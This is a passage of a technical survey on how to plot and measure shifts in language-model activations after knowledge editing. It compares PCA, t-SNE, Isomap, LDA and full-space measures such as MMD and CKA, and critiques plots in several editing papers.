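With Norm-Anchor Scaling, the cloud stayed close to the original. This is weaker evidence, because the activations could have moved in directions the plot doesn't show. Some of these movements would show up in the distance between the means, which would be 5 in the made-up dataset even though the plot shows no movement. But the distance would be zero if half the points moved by +5 and the other half by −5, because the difference between the means is the average of all the individual movements.

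The paper is not entirely clear about which vectors the plot shows. The text describes them as target-layer representations, but the caption describes them as target-module representations. The first term could mean the running sum after the edited layer, and the second could mean the output of the feed-forward block alone. If the block's output varies less than the running sum, a change of the same size would look larger in a plot of the block's output.

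The plotted edits may also have caused more drift than standard MEMIT would have. The part of the paper that contains the plot sets the key statistic C to the identity matrix for its analysis and sequential-editing experiments. If the plotted runs used this setting, they lacked the usual protection for ordinary keys.

The model probably collapsed between the two edit counts. In the paper's long runs on Llama3-8B, MEMIT's overall editing score (the harmonic mean of efficacy, generalisation and specificity) had dropped to 60 or below by 400 edits. If the plotted model behaved similarly, the plot at 500 edits shows a collapsed model's activations, but not whether the drift came before the collapse. Finding that out would take several plots between 100 and 400 edits.

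### t-SNE

PCA keeps directions, whereas t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) tries to keep neighbours. For each activation xᵢ, it converts distances to the other points into probabilities:

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

where k runs over every point except i. Close points get high probabilities and distant ones get almost none. The width σᵢ differs from point to point, and the program sets it so that each point has the same effective number of neighbours. The user chooses this number, often about 30. Its name is perplexity, because the formula is the same as for text.

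The program averages the two directions to get pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n. It then gives every point a position yᵢ in the plane and computes matching probabilities there, with a formula that falls off more slowly:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σₖ,ₗ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹

where the sum covers all pairs of different points. Starting from random positions or from a PCA plot, it moves the points by gradient descent to reduce

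Σᵢ,ⱼ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

The method penalises placing true neighbours far apart much more than placing unrelated points close together. The resulting plot preserves which points are near each other, but discards the original directions and most information about long distances. It also introduces distortions that affect how to read the size of clusters and the gaps between them.

The unedited and edited activations have to go into the same t-SNE run. Standard t-SNE has no formula for placing new points, so the edited activations can't be added to a map fitted on the unedited ones. Separate runs aren't directly comparable because they can differ by any rotation or reflection, and a different random start can rearrange the clusters.

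If we draw 1,000 prompts from the made-up dataset, with normally distributed coordinates, the 30 nearest neighbours of a point in the middle of the unedited cloud lie within about 1 unit of it, but its own edited version is 5 units away. A joint t-SNE run with a perplexity of 30 would therefore treat the point and its edited version as practically unrelated, and would mostly separate the two sets. This makes t-SNE better than PCA at revealing a small but systematic shift, but worse at showing how large it is.

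UMAP, a more recent method, also builds a graph of nearest neighbours and arranges the points to match it, but with a different objective function. It usually runs faster and can place new points on an existing plot, so a researcher can fit it on the unedited activations and then add the edited ones. Its axes and long distances need the same caution as those of t-SNE.

### AlphaEdit's t-SNE plot

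Fang and colleagues used t-SNE to support AlphaEdit. They recorded the model's hidden representations of 1,000 randomly selected factual prompts before and after 2,000 sequential edits. They then reduced these representations to two dimensions and plotted them, with curves along the top and right showing how densely the points lie along each axis.

To interpret the plot, readers also need to know the layer, the token position, the t-SNE settings and which sets of activations went into each run. The last matters most because gradient descent in t-SNE leaves the centre of all the points where it started, normally close to zero. If the activations before and after editing had been in separate runs, both clouds would be centred on about the same place, however far the edit had moved them. The plots for older editors show the edited cloud away from the original, which suggests a joint run.

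With a joint run for each editor, the plots would still not share a scale. Each run places its points independently, so a gap twice as wide in one plot as in another would not mean twice the shift. A single run containing every editor would put them all on the same axes, but the results for AlphaEdit would then depend partly on which other editors were included.

The marginal curves are less informative than they appear. The axes of a t-SNE plot have no fixed meaning, so rotating the plot would change the curves but not the model. Different clouds can also have identical curves. If the unedited points are spread evenly along one diagonal of a square and the edited points evenly along the other, the two groups have the same curve on each axis.

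The AlphaEdit cloud seems to stay in place after 2,000 edits, but at the same edit count Suresh and Hariharan measured a drop in CounterFact specificity of about 20 points on Llama3-8B and 8 points on GPT-J. These results don't contradict each other, because the plot used general factual prompts and specificity is measured on neighbourhood prompts. Answers about subjects similar to the edited ones may therefore change even when the cloud stays in place.

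### Isomap

When data lie on a curved surface, the straight-line distance between two points can understate how far apart they are along the surface. On a ring of radius 1, opposite points are 2 units apart in a straight line but about 3.14 apart along the ring. Isomap is designed to preserve the distance along the surface, so one study of model editing applied a modified version of it to ring-shaped data.

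The method has three steps:

1. Connect each activation to its k nearest neighbours, and give each link the length of the distance it covers.
2. Find the shortest path through these links between every pair of points.
3. Arrange the points in the plane so that straight-line distances match the path lengths as well as possible.

The third step is classical multidimensional scaling. Let D be the table of squared path lengths, and let J = I − (1/n)11ᵀ, where 1 is a column of ones. The program computes B = −½JDJ, takes the two eigenvectors of B with the largest eigenvalues, and multiplies each by the square root of its eigenvalue to get the two plotted coordinates of every point. If the path lengths were ordinary straight-line distances, the result would match PCA.

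Isomap preserves large-scale layout better than t-SNE does, but it depends heavily on the links. A single false link can create a shortcut between distant parts of the surface. If k is too small, the graph may break into disconnected pieces, and the program has to drop some points or add artificial links.

Before-and-after data are prone to this problem because a shift can leave few links between the two sets. In the made-up dataset, with k = 10 and the same 1,000 prompts as before, a central point's nearest neighbours are all in its own cloud. The only links between the clouds are usually among a few outliers near the ends of the long axis, where points are so sparse that the edited versions count as neighbours. The shortest path from a central point to its edited version runs out to one of these outliers, across to the other cloud, and back. This path is roughly 60 units long, although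 the edit moved the point by only 5.

As with PCA, researchers can fit Isomap on the unedited activations and then place the edited ones using their distances to the fitted points. This avoids false paths through the edited points. However, Isomap then positions each edited point using its nearest unedited neighbours, so the plot may not show movement away from the original surface.

### Linear discriminant analysis

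PCA, t-SNE and Isomap never use the information about which points came from the edited model. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) does, and it looks for the direction that best separates the labelled groups. This makes it a supervised method. It chooses the direction w that maximises

(wᵀS_B w) / (wᵀS_W w)

where S_B measures the scatter between the group means and S_W the scatter of points around their own group's mean. For two groups with means μ₁ and μ₂, the answer is w = S_W⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂), up to scale. Two groups give only one useful axis, so the second dimension of an LDA plot has to come from somewhere else.

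In the made-up dataset, LDA selects the third coordinate and separates the groups by fifty times their spread. It would also find a shift of 0.5, or five times the spread, which pooled PCA would miss. LDA preserves the contrast between the groups and discards everything else, including how large the difference is compared with ordinary variation in other directions, so a small shift in a direction with little variation can look as large as a big shift in a direction that varies more.

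A more serious problem arises when there are more dimensions than points. Take three points in a plane that do not lie on one line, and put any two of them in group A and the third in group B. The two A points merge into a single dot, separate from the B point, when viewed along the line that joins them. The separation is perfect whichever point is in group B, so it carries no information about the groups.

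The same is true in higher dimensions. In a space of d dimensions, any d + 1 points in general position (with no accidental alignments) can be split perfectly into any two groups. A thousand prompts recorded before and after editing give 2,000 points, far fewer than the 4,097 that Llama-3-8B's activations allow, so a suitable direction would separate them even with random labels. With so few points, S_W has no inverse because the points within each group don't vary at all in some directions. Some LDA programs discard those directions, while others add a small constant to S_W, which can produce this false separation.

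The remedy is to fit LDA on some of the prompts and plot the others, keeping both versions of each prompt on the same side of the split. Only real differences between the groups will carry over to the new prompts. Repeating this with the before and after labels swapped in a random half of the pairs shows how much separation to expect by chance.

### Separating edited facts from unedited ones

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Edited Knowledge in Language Models*, used LDA with edited and unedited facts as the groups, rather than activations before and after editing. They wanted to tell whether an answer came from an edit or from the model's original training, without access to the unedited model. They projected the last token's activation at the last layer onto the single LDA axis and gave each point a random height so that the dots would not overlap.

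For GPT-J with facts from ZsRE, LDA separated the edited facts under ROME and, less clearly, under MEMIT. It did not separate them under MEND or MALMEN, two editors that train a second network to predict the weight changes, or in the unedited model, which served as a control.

Youssef and colleagues note that PCA and t-SNE, which are unsupervised, did not help with MEND and MALMEN either, so they agreed with the supervised projection, LDA, for these two editors. They don't report the same comparison for ROME and MEMIT, where LDA did find a difference, so their results don't show that PCA or t-SNE would have missed it.

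LDA's failure to separate the points on the unedited model is reassuring. The study had about 2,000 facts for this control, fewer than the number of dimensions in GPT-J's activations, so an unrestricted LDA fitted on all the plotted points could have separated them perfectly. Either the plot shows facts left out of the fit, or the program discarded or damped the directions that allow false separation.

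Classifiers tested on new facts provide stronger evidence. The researchers trained a classifier on 126 facts, half of them edited, using either the last-layer activations or the 1,000 highest next-token probabilities. The table gives F1 scores for GPT-J on ZsRE, where guessing would score about 50%.

| Editor | Activations | Output probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 48.0% | 46.3% |
| ROME | 96.8% | 96.4% |
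| MEMIT | 80.2% | 86.7% |
| MEND | 60.4% | 81.9% |
| MALMEN | 49.7% | 74.0% |

The MALMEN row shows that a negative result does not rule out a difference in the activations. The classifier did no better than chance with the activations but reached 74.0% with the output probabilities. The model computes those probabilities from the final activation, so any difference in them must already be present in that activation. The classifier could not pick it up in that form from 126 examples, and a projection can miss a difference for the same reason.

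Some of the separation also seems to reflect differences in the answers rather than the editing. When the researchers tested MEMIT on edited and unedited facts with the same answer, the F1 score of a classifier using both kinds of input fell from 88.7% to 71.3%. A before-and-after study partly avoids this problem by using identical prompts, but the edited model may still answer them differently, and the final activations will reflect that.

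Below the first edited layer, the edited and unedited models compute the same activations for the same prompt. In GPT-J, where ROME edits layer 7, classifiers trained on the activations began to beat chance only around layers 7 and 8. Researchers comparing activations before and after an edit can therefore test their whole plotting procedure on a layer below the edit first. Any shift in that plot comes from the recording or the projection.

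## Reading the plot without being misled

Most published t-SNE plots of edited models show two clouds of activations that either overlap or have a gap between them. Researchers tend to take an overlap to mean that the edit didn't disturb the model, a gap to mean that the representations shifted, and a wider gap to mean that they shifted more. The t-SNE formulas support only part of this interpretation.

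### Gaps, sizes and outliers

In the made-up dataset, the edit moves every point by 5. With a perplexity of 30, t-SNE gives a point in the middle of the cloud a width σᵢ of about 0.35, so it gives that point's edited version a weight of exp(−5² / (2 × 0.35²)), or about 10⁻⁴⁴. If the edit moved every point by 50 instead, the weight would be even smaller, but both weights are effectively zero. Apart from a few outliers, the neighbour probabilities are the same in both cases, so they provide no basis for drawing the second gap ten times wider. A gap can show that most edited activations are no longer close neighbours of the originals, but readers can infer very little from its width about how far they moved.

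Cloud sizes are just as unreliable, because t-SNE sets σᵢ separately for each point. If every distance within a cloud grows tenfold, each σᵢ also grows tenfold and the probabilities stay the same. An edited cloud that has separated from the original and spread to ten times its width would therefore look about as compact as before. Liu and colleagues saw activations spread out under MEMIT in a PCA plot, but t-SNE could have hidden most of that spread.

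t-SNE can also hide outliers. However remote a point is, t-SNE widens σᵢ until the point has about 30 effective neighbours, and the averaging step guarantees it at least 1/2n of the total probability. This pulls the point towards the others whether it lies 100 or 1,000 units away. If an edit ruined the activations of three prompts out of 1,000, the plot might show three ordinary dots at the edge of the cloud. A low perplexity causes the opposite problem. Each point then responds to only a handful of others, so chance groupings in random data can look like real clusters.

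UMAP has similar problems. It gives a neighbour at distance d the weight exp(−(d − ρᵢ) / σᵢ), where ρᵢ is the distance to the nearest neighbour and σᵢ again adapts to each point. Multiplying every distance by ten leaves these weights unchanged. UMAP's graph often links each point to only 15 neighbours, so almost no links would join the two clouds in the made-up dataset, whether the shift was 5 or 50. The clouds' relative position in the plot would depend largely on where the program initially placed them.

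### A reversed cloud and a distance without units

One plot in the AlphaEdit paper shows Llama-3 before and after editing with RECT, an older editor that makes its weight updates sparser. Fang and colleagues describe the trend of the distribution as "completely reversed", presumably because the two clouds of points slope in opposite directions.

A t-SNE layout and its mirror image are equally good, so separate runs for the two clouds could produce this reversal without any change in the model. A joint run makes this less likely, since a mirror image would flip both clouds together. But if the clouds share almost no neighbours, a joint run can also flip one cloud alone, because the objective hardly depends on which edited point faces which unedited one. In either case, the reversal is weak evidence of a change in the model.

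Fang and colleagues also put numbers on the shift, using four measures:

- D1 and D2 are the overlaps between the before and after density curves along the two plotted axes.
- H is the Hausdorff distance. For each point in either cloud, find the nearest point in the other cloud, then take the largest of these distances.
- P is the share of edited points that fall within the confidence region of the unedited cloud.

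They applied these measures to older editors with and without AlphaEdit's projection step, and the step reduced the shift on every measure for every model. The measures appear to be calculated from the plot's coordinates, because the paper introduces them as a way to quantify the scatter points and curves in the t-SNE figure. If so, the plot's distortions also affect the measures, and their agreement with the plot isn't independent confirmation.

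D1 and D2 change when the plot is rotated. For example, two round, normally distributed clouds with a standard deviation of 1 and centres 4 units apart horizontally overlap by about 5% on the horizontal axis and 100% on the vertical axis, an average of 52%. Rotating the plot by 45 degrees makes the overlap about 16% on both axes, so the average falls by more than two-thirds even though the layout is equally good.

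The Hausdorff distance doesn't change under rotation, but it has no fixed unit, because t-SNE runs don't share a scale. A single point can also determine the result. If 999 points stay still and one lands 30 units from all the others, the Hausdorff distance is 30, whereas moving every point by 3 units gives a distance of at most 3.

P has a different weakness, since a cloud that had shrunk to a single point at the original centre would get a perfect score.

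### Conflicting pictures of AlphaEdit

Fang and colleagues found minimal shift under AlphaEdit on all three of their models. Two later papers that use AlphaEdit as a baseline got different results. *DeltaEdit* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports significant shifts on Llama3-8B but not on GPT2-XL, and *MetaKE* reports a visible shift on several models. All three papers applied t-SNE to the activations for 1,000 randomly chosen factual prompts.

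| Source | Model | Edits | Edits per weight update | Reported shift under AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Llama3-8B, GPT-J, GPT2-XL | 2,000 | 100 in the main experiments | Minimal |
| Cao and colleagues | Llama3-8B | 3,000 | 1 | Significant |
| Cao and colleagues | GPT2-XL | 3,000 | 1 | Not significant |
| *MetaKE* | Several | 2,000 in the main experiments | 100 in the main experiments | Visible |

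The first two papers differ most obviously in the number of edits. Llama3-8B might start to shift between 2,000 and 3,000 edits, although Suresh and Hariharan found that AlphaEdit's benchmark results stayed stable up to 3,000.

Batch size differs far more. In batches of 100, 2,000 edits take 20 weight updates, while 3,000 single edits take 3,000, or 150 times as many. This can matter because the editor computes new keys and targets from a model that earlier updates have already changed, so with single edits, errors have many more chances to compound. If the keys and target values for a single layer were fixed, AlphaEdit's formula would give the same final weights whether the facts were edited one at a time or all together, because each update accounts for every earlier key.

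The choice of facts may also affect how large a shift the plot shows. Cao and colleagues used CounterFact for their plots, while Fang and colleagues don't name a dataset when describing theirs. In the DeltaEdit experiments on Llama3-8B, AlphaEdit and DeltaEdit had similar efficacy on ZsRE (94.49% and 94.94%), but on CounterFact, specificity was 64.44% with AlphaEdit and 78.67% with DeltaEdit. Cao and colleagues suggest that edits interfere less on ZsRE because its answers are less alike. A plot made after ZsRE edits might therefore show a smaller shift.

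The specificity gap on CounterFact makes it more plausible that AlphaEdit disturbed Llama3-8B more than DeltaEdit did. But Cao and colleagues also call the small shift under DeltaEdit the critical factor in preserving the model's general abilities. The plot can't establish this because it shows only that the two occurred together.

The *MetaKE* result is harder to reconcile with the original. The paper's main experiments use the same edit count and batch size as Fang and colleagues, although its discussion of the plot doesn't give either number. On Llama3-8B, its AlphaEdit run had a CounterFact specificity of 77.16%, compared with 67.88% in the original paper. On GPT2-XL, the two papers' scores are almost identical, at 66.05% and 66.39%. If the plots came from these runs, the Llama3-8B model with the visible shift preserved more neighbourhood answers than the one with the minimal shift, and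 edit count and batch size can't explain why the plots differ. That leaves the prompts, the layer, the token position, the t-SNE settings and the authors' judgement of what counts as a visible shift.

Readers can find out which models all three papers used, and the edit count, batch size and dataset behind Cao and colleagues' plots. The plot descriptions omit the layer, token position, perplexity and random seed, and whether the activations were projected in a single t-SNE run. The code for AlphaEdit and MetaKE is public, so other researchers could at least try several settings.

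A more direct test would apply AlphaEdit to Llama3-8B in four runs, one for each combination of edit count (2,000 or 3,000) and batch size (1 or 100). All four runs should use facts from the same dataset, and the edited models should appear in one joint plot with the unedited model. A shift in both runs with batches of 1 but neither run with batches of 100 would point to batch size, while a shift only at 3,000 edits would point to the edit count. If none of the edited models shifted, the explanation would probably be the dataset, the recordings or the projection.

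### Whose editor moves least

In the AlphaEdit, DeltaEdit and MetaKE papers, each paper's own editor shows the smaller shift. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows the same for its editor, MOSE. MOSE multiplies the weight matrix by an orthogonal matrix instead of adding an update to it. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths.

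The t-SNE plot compares MOSE with RECT on Llama3-8B after 2,000 edits. It shows two clouds of activations for each method, which separate clearly under RECT and nearly coincide under MOSE. The caption describes the clouds as activations before and after editing, but according to the text, one cloud shows each edited fact with only its own weight update applied, and the other shows the same facts with all 2,000 updates applied. If the text is right, the plot measures how much the other edits disturb each edited fact, not how far the model has moved from its unedited state. The single-update condition is also artificial, because the editor computed most of those updates for a model that already contained earlier edits.

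The plot leaves out AlphaEdit, the strongest alternative to MOSE in the paper's results. The large visual contrast is therefore between MOSE and RECT, a much weaker editor. After 4,000 CounterFact edits to Llama3-8B, locality was 0.25 for RECT, 0.78 for AlphaEdit and 0.90 for MOSE.

Xu and colleagues write that they wanted to guard against projection artefacts, but they don't name a safeguard in that sentence. The PCA plots in their appendix are a partial one. After 1,000 edits, these plots also show a large separation under RECT and a small one under MOSE. Agreement between two projection methods makes a real difference between these editors more likely, as long as the PCA plots use shared axes. Fitting the projection separately before and after editing would be especially misleading for MOSE. If the incoming keys stayed the same, MOSE's orthogonal matrix would preserve every distance between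 the edited matrix's outputs. Separate t-SNE runs on those outputs would then have the same solutions before and after editing, however far MOSE had rotated them.

The agreement among the four papers is weaker evidence than it looks. Each editor may well cause less shift than its rivals, since several were designed to limit interference. But authors choose the layer, prompts, edit count, competitors and random seed, and they have little reason to publish a plot in which their own method looks worse. If two editors are equally good and each seed is equally likely to favour either one, a researcher who tries five seeds has a 97% chance of finding at least one plot that favours the new editor. There is no evidence that any of these authors picked seeds this way, but a single plot can't rule it out.

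AlphaEdit seems to leave the activations in place in the paper that introduced it, but shifts them in two papers that propose alternatives to it. Differences in the experiments may explain some of this disagreement, especially in the DeltaEdit paper.

Selection also affects the evidence for the shift explanation. A paper that proposes an editor usually reports better scores for it than for its rivals. If authors include a plot only when it shows a smaller shift for their own editor, small shifts will appear alongside good scores in published papers even if the two are unrelated.

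The plot in *Multimodal Knowledge Edit-Scoped Generalization for Online Recursive MLLM Editing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) favours the paper's own editor, ScopeEdit, less clearly. It shows hidden states for unrelated inputs in models that process both images and text, before editing, after one edit and after 100. The activations drifted clearly under MEND but stayed close to the originals under both ScopeEdit and an earlier rival, M-ORE. Because the plot doesn't separate ScopeEdit from M-ORE, the evidence for preferring ScopeEdit comes from its scores.

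### Checks on a plot

Five checks can show whether an apparent shift depends on the projection or the recording.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Does the gap appear with every random seed, at perplexities of 10, 30 and 100? | Most edited activations have probably left their originals' neighbourhoods. | The gap depends on the layout, so the plot is poor evidence of a shift. |
| Do two recordings of the unedited model overlap? | The recording process doesn't create a visible gap by itself. | A recording error or numerical noise could explain the gap. |
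| Are the lines joining each prompt's two points short? | Most activations have probably kept their neighbours. | The edit may have rearranged the activations, even if the clouds overlap. |
| Is the gap between the cloud centres larger than it is with shuffled labels? | The difference between the models is systematic. | The plot shows no common shift, although activations may have moved in different directions. |
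| Does a measurement in the full space also show the shift? | The shift is not just a product of the projection. | The projection has probably exaggerated it. |

Trying larger perplexities can also give a rough idea of a shift's size. In the made-up dataset, shifts of 5 and 50 look alike at a perplexity of 30 but may look different at 500, where each point's neighbourhood is much wider. With a shift of 5, about a tenth of a central point's neighbour weight would then go to the other cloud, which should draw the clouds together. With a shift of 50, almost none of its weight would go to the other cloud.

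The second recording of the unedited model should use the same prompts in different batches, as in the protocol above. Each point's nearest neighbour should then be its duplicate, and the clouds should coincide. This control matters more for t-SNE than for PCA, because t-SNE can turn a tiny but consistent difference into a clear gap. A change in numerical precision that shifted every activation in the same direction might be enough to cause one.

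Drawing a line between each activation's positions before and after the edit can show changes that aren't visible in the outlines of the two clouds. If activations were spread evenly around a ring and an edit sent each one to the opposite side, the before and after clouds would be identical, with the same centre and density curves, but every line would cross the middle. On a t-SNE plot, though, a long line suggests only that the two versions of an activation are no longer neighbours.

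The label test shuffles the labels within pairs, as for LDA, and measures the gap between the centres after each of about 1,000 shuffles. If the real gap is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. The same t-SNE layout works for every shuffle, but PCA fitted only on the unedited activations needs a new fit each time. With 1,000 prompts, even a very small shift can pass this test if it is consistent, so passing doesn't mean the shift is large or harmful.

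The full-space comparison is worth making even when the plot shows no gap. If the two disagree, the full-space measurement shows more reliably than the plot how far the activations moved.

### What a good plot is still useful for

A plot can help a researcher choose which prompts to read. PCA with paired lines works well for this, because a few activations that moved a long way along the plotted axes will stand out. If their prompts all concern subjects similar to an edited one, the edit has probably leaked to those subjects. If the prompts are all unusually long, the script may have recorded the wrong token.

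Colouring the points by topic can show whether one kind of prompt moved while the rest stayed in place, which a single average would hide. Plots from successive checkpoints can suggest when the movement began and where to save more checkpoints.

A pattern seen in the plot is a hypothesis that needs testing on new prompts. If prompts about geography seem to drift more than the others, the researcher could collect another 1,000 prompts, choose in advance a measure of drift in the full representation space, and compare the topics again. If the researcher reused the original prompts, a pattern that arose in them by chance could be mistaken for a confirmed result.

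## Measuring the shift in the full activation space

Measuring the shift in the full activation space avoids the distortions of a plot, but the result still depends on the measure, because each one detects some kinds of change and misses others. An edit can move every activation in the same direction, move each one differently, stretch the whole set, or swap two activations.

### Movement of points and clouds

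Let h₁, …, hₙ be the unedited model's activations for n prompts at one layer and token position, and let h′₁, …, h′ₙ be the edited model's. Mean paired displacement is the average distance that the activations moved:

(1/n) Σᵢ ‖h′ᵢ − hᵢ‖

Cosine distance compares only directions. For one prompt it is

1 − (hᵢ · h′ᵢ) / (‖hᵢ‖ ‖h′ᵢ‖)

which is 0 if the activation still points the same way and 1 if it has turned by 90 degrees.

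Both are paired measures, because they compare each prompt's activation before and after the edit. Distribution-level measures compare the whole cloud of activations before the edit with the cloud after it, ignoring which point belongs to which prompt. The simplest is the centroid distance, ‖μ′ − μ‖, where μ and μ′ are the means of the clouds before and after the edit. It misses movements that cancel out.

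Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the whole clouds. It needs a kernel k(x, y), a score that is high when two points are close, such as exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2s²). Then

MMD² = average k(hᵢ, hⱼ) + average k(h′ᵢ, h′ⱼ) − 2 × average k(hᵢ, h′ⱼ)

MMD is zero for identical clouds. With the kernel above, the last term is close to zero once the clouds are far apart compared with s, so MMD is nearly the same for a shift of 5 as for a shift of 50. With the negative distance, −‖x − y‖, as the kernel, MMD keeps growing as the clouds move apart. MMD² then equals the energy distance, which *Persistent Convolution* (2026) defines as twice the average distance between the clouds minus the average distance within each.

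Another way to test for a difference is to train a classifier to tell the edited model's activations from the unedited model's on some prompts, then test it on others, where 50% accuracy means it found no difference. Like MMD with a narrow kernel, accuracy stops rising once the two sets of activations have separated, however much farther apart they move.

### Relations among the activations

Other measures ask whether the activations have kept their arrangement relative to one another. Put the activations in the rows of two matrices, X and X′, and subtract each matrix's mean row. Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) is

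CKA = ‖XᵀX′‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖X′ᵀX′‖)

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA compares the two tables of dot products between prompts, and a score of 1 means that the tables match up to a scale factor.

Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, introduced a measure specifically for model editing. They record a set of related entities, such as the months of the year, and build a table D₀ of the distances between every pair in the unedited model and a table D* for the edited one. Their measure is

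R(D*) = ‖D* − D₀‖ / ‖D₀‖

A value of zero means that every entity has kept its distance from the others. They write that it means every entity has kept its location, but the whole set could have moved or rotated together.

### Change relative to a direction's usual size

The directional measure of Ren and colleagues asks how unusual a change is for the direction in which it occurs. They take the principal directions u₁, u₂, … of the unedited activations, as in PCA. The usual size of direction k is the root mean square of the centred activations along it, which equals σₖ/√n, where σₖ is the singular value for that direction. If an edit changes an activation by δ, then

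Rₖ = |uₖ · δ| / (σₖ/√n)

A change of 0.1 gives Rₖ = 10 in a direction whose usual size is 0.01, but Rₖ = 0.01 in a direction whose usual size is 10.

Usual sizes vary enormously in real models. At layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Ren and colleagues found a largest singular value of 194.1 and a smallest of 0.00000338, a ratio of about 57 million. The same change would have an Rₖ about 57 million times higher in the weakest direction than in the strongest. However, if they used 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps only about seven significant digits, the smallest singular values may be mostly rounding error.

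Ren and colleagues treat a large Rₖ as a sign of risk, not as a failure in itself. They don't assume that the weak directions carry meaning or that edits concentrate their effects there.

### Three points on a line

Suppose a model places three entities on a line at 0, 1 and 3. The table shows how the measures respond to three edits.

| Edit | New positions | Mean displacement | Centroid distance | Energy distance | Linear CKA | R(D*) |
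|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 10 to all | 10, 11, 13 | 10 | 10 | 17.33 | 1 | 0 |
| Swap the first and third | 3, 1, 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.38 |
| Double all | 0, 2, 6 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0.89 | 1 | 1 |

The swap changes the distance between the first two entities from 1 to 2 and the distance between the last two from 2 to 1, while the third distance stays at 3. Each distance appears twice in the table D, so R(D*) is √4 / √28, or about 0.38.

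Adding 10 is the largest change by mean displacement, and doubling is the largest by R(D*). The swap is the only edit that changes linear CKA, although it leaves the cloud identical and every distribution-level measure at zero. (Cosine distance is of no use here, because points on a line can only keep their direction or reverse it.)

CKA stays as high as 0.86 because the swap is close to a reflection of the line, and reflections don't lower CKA. If the entities had started at 0, 1 and 2, the swap would have been an exact reflection, with a CKA of 1 and an R(D*) of 0. That case is an exception to Nishi and colleagues' statement that R(D*) is nonzero when two entities swap places.

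The choice of measure has reversed a conclusion. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) compared CodeLlama-7B's activations for 164 programming problems written in Python and in other languages. The correlation between similarity and the ratio of the programs' lengths was +0.85 with cosine similarity and −0.35 with linear CKA. Python looked unusually similar to the other languages under cosine similarity but unusually different under CKA. Part of the reason is that the cosine scores used one averaged vector per program, while CKA used every token.

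### Changes that later layers ignore

Ideally, a measure of the shift would ignore changes that don't affect the model's output. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) start from this principle in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* and show that two trained models can give nearly the same output probabilities and still have dissimilar representations. A large shift therefore doesn't necessarily mean a large change in behaviour.

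In GPT-2 and GPT-J, adding the same number to every coordinate of an activation has no effect on the output. Both models pass the running sum through LayerNorm before every block and before the output layer, and LayerNorm subtracts the average of the vector's coordinates. Adding 1 to all 4,096 coordinates in GPT-J would therefore move each activation by a distance of 64 without changing any answers. Llama models use RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the average, so the same movement could affect their answers.

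Both kinds of normalization remove a vector's length (apart from a tiny constant in the divisor), so doubling an activation doesn't change what the next block receives. But the block adds its output to the unnormalized running sum. Suppose the running sum is (1, 0) and the next block adds (0, 1), for a total of (1, 1). If an edit doubles the running sum, the block still adds (0, 1) and the total is (2, 1), so the block's contribution is half as large relative to the rest.

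Uniform rescaling is therefore harmless just before the final normalization, but it can matter at an earlier layer. Neither CKA nor R(D*) handles both cases correctly, because CKA always ignores rescaling and R(D*) always counts it.

Rotation is a more serious problem for CKA. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) introduced CKA for neural networks and compared networks trained from different random starting points. It makes sense to ignore rotation there, because such networks can learn the same features in different coordinates, each with later layers trained on its own coordinates. An edited model, however, keeps the later layers that were trained on the original coordinates. A rotation that turned the direction for "Seattle" into the direction for "Paris" would change the answer while leaving CKA at 1 and R(D*) at 0.

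This matters most for MOSE, because CKA and R(D*) can't detect the rotation it applies to the edited matrix's outputs. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports cosine similarity alongside CKA because a pure rotation lowers cosine similarity but not CKA.

### A few very large coordinates

In some language models, a few coordinates of the hidden representation are far larger than the rest. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a common definition that calls an activation "massive" if its magnitude is above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found values around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but a maximum of 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In models with very large values in the middle layers, one or two principal components accounted for 50% to 90% of the variance there.

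These coordinates can hide almost any other change. If a vector has one coordinate of 1,000 and 4,095 coordinates of 1, an edit that reverses the sign of all the small coordinates produces a cosine distance of only 0.008. Without the large coordinate, the distance would be 2, the maximum. Euclidean measures have a similar problem. The reversal moves the vector by 128, but a 10% change in the large coordinate alone moves it by 100.

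*"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) reports this problem in Gemma models, where it compares how they represent negation in different languages. The largest coordinate substantially inflated the cosine similarity between languages in two of the models, so the paper sets it to zero before calculating any cosine. For edited models, it is safer to report the result both with and without the large coordinates, because an edit that changes one of them could do real harm.

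Rₖ avoids this problem by dividing the shift along each direction by that direction's usual size, but it can give too much weight to directions that are mostly noise.

### Whether similarity measures follow behaviour

*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) proposes judging measures of representation similarity by whether they respond to changes that affect a model's behaviour and not to other changes.

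To test whether the measures detect important losses, they removed principal components from the last layer of BERT, an early language model, starting with the smallest. They measured the loss with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations to label sentences as positive or negative. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the usual difference between two models trained from different random seeds. CKA didn't reach this threshold until they had removed 97% of the components, by which point the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%, with chance at 50%.

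Two other measures detected the change earlier. Orthogonal Procrustes distance rotates one set of activations to match the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference. It detected the change after about 85% of the components were removed, when accuracy was 70%. PWCCA, which looks for correlated directions in the two sets and largely ignores how much each direction varies, detected it after only about 55% were removed, when accuracy was 75%.

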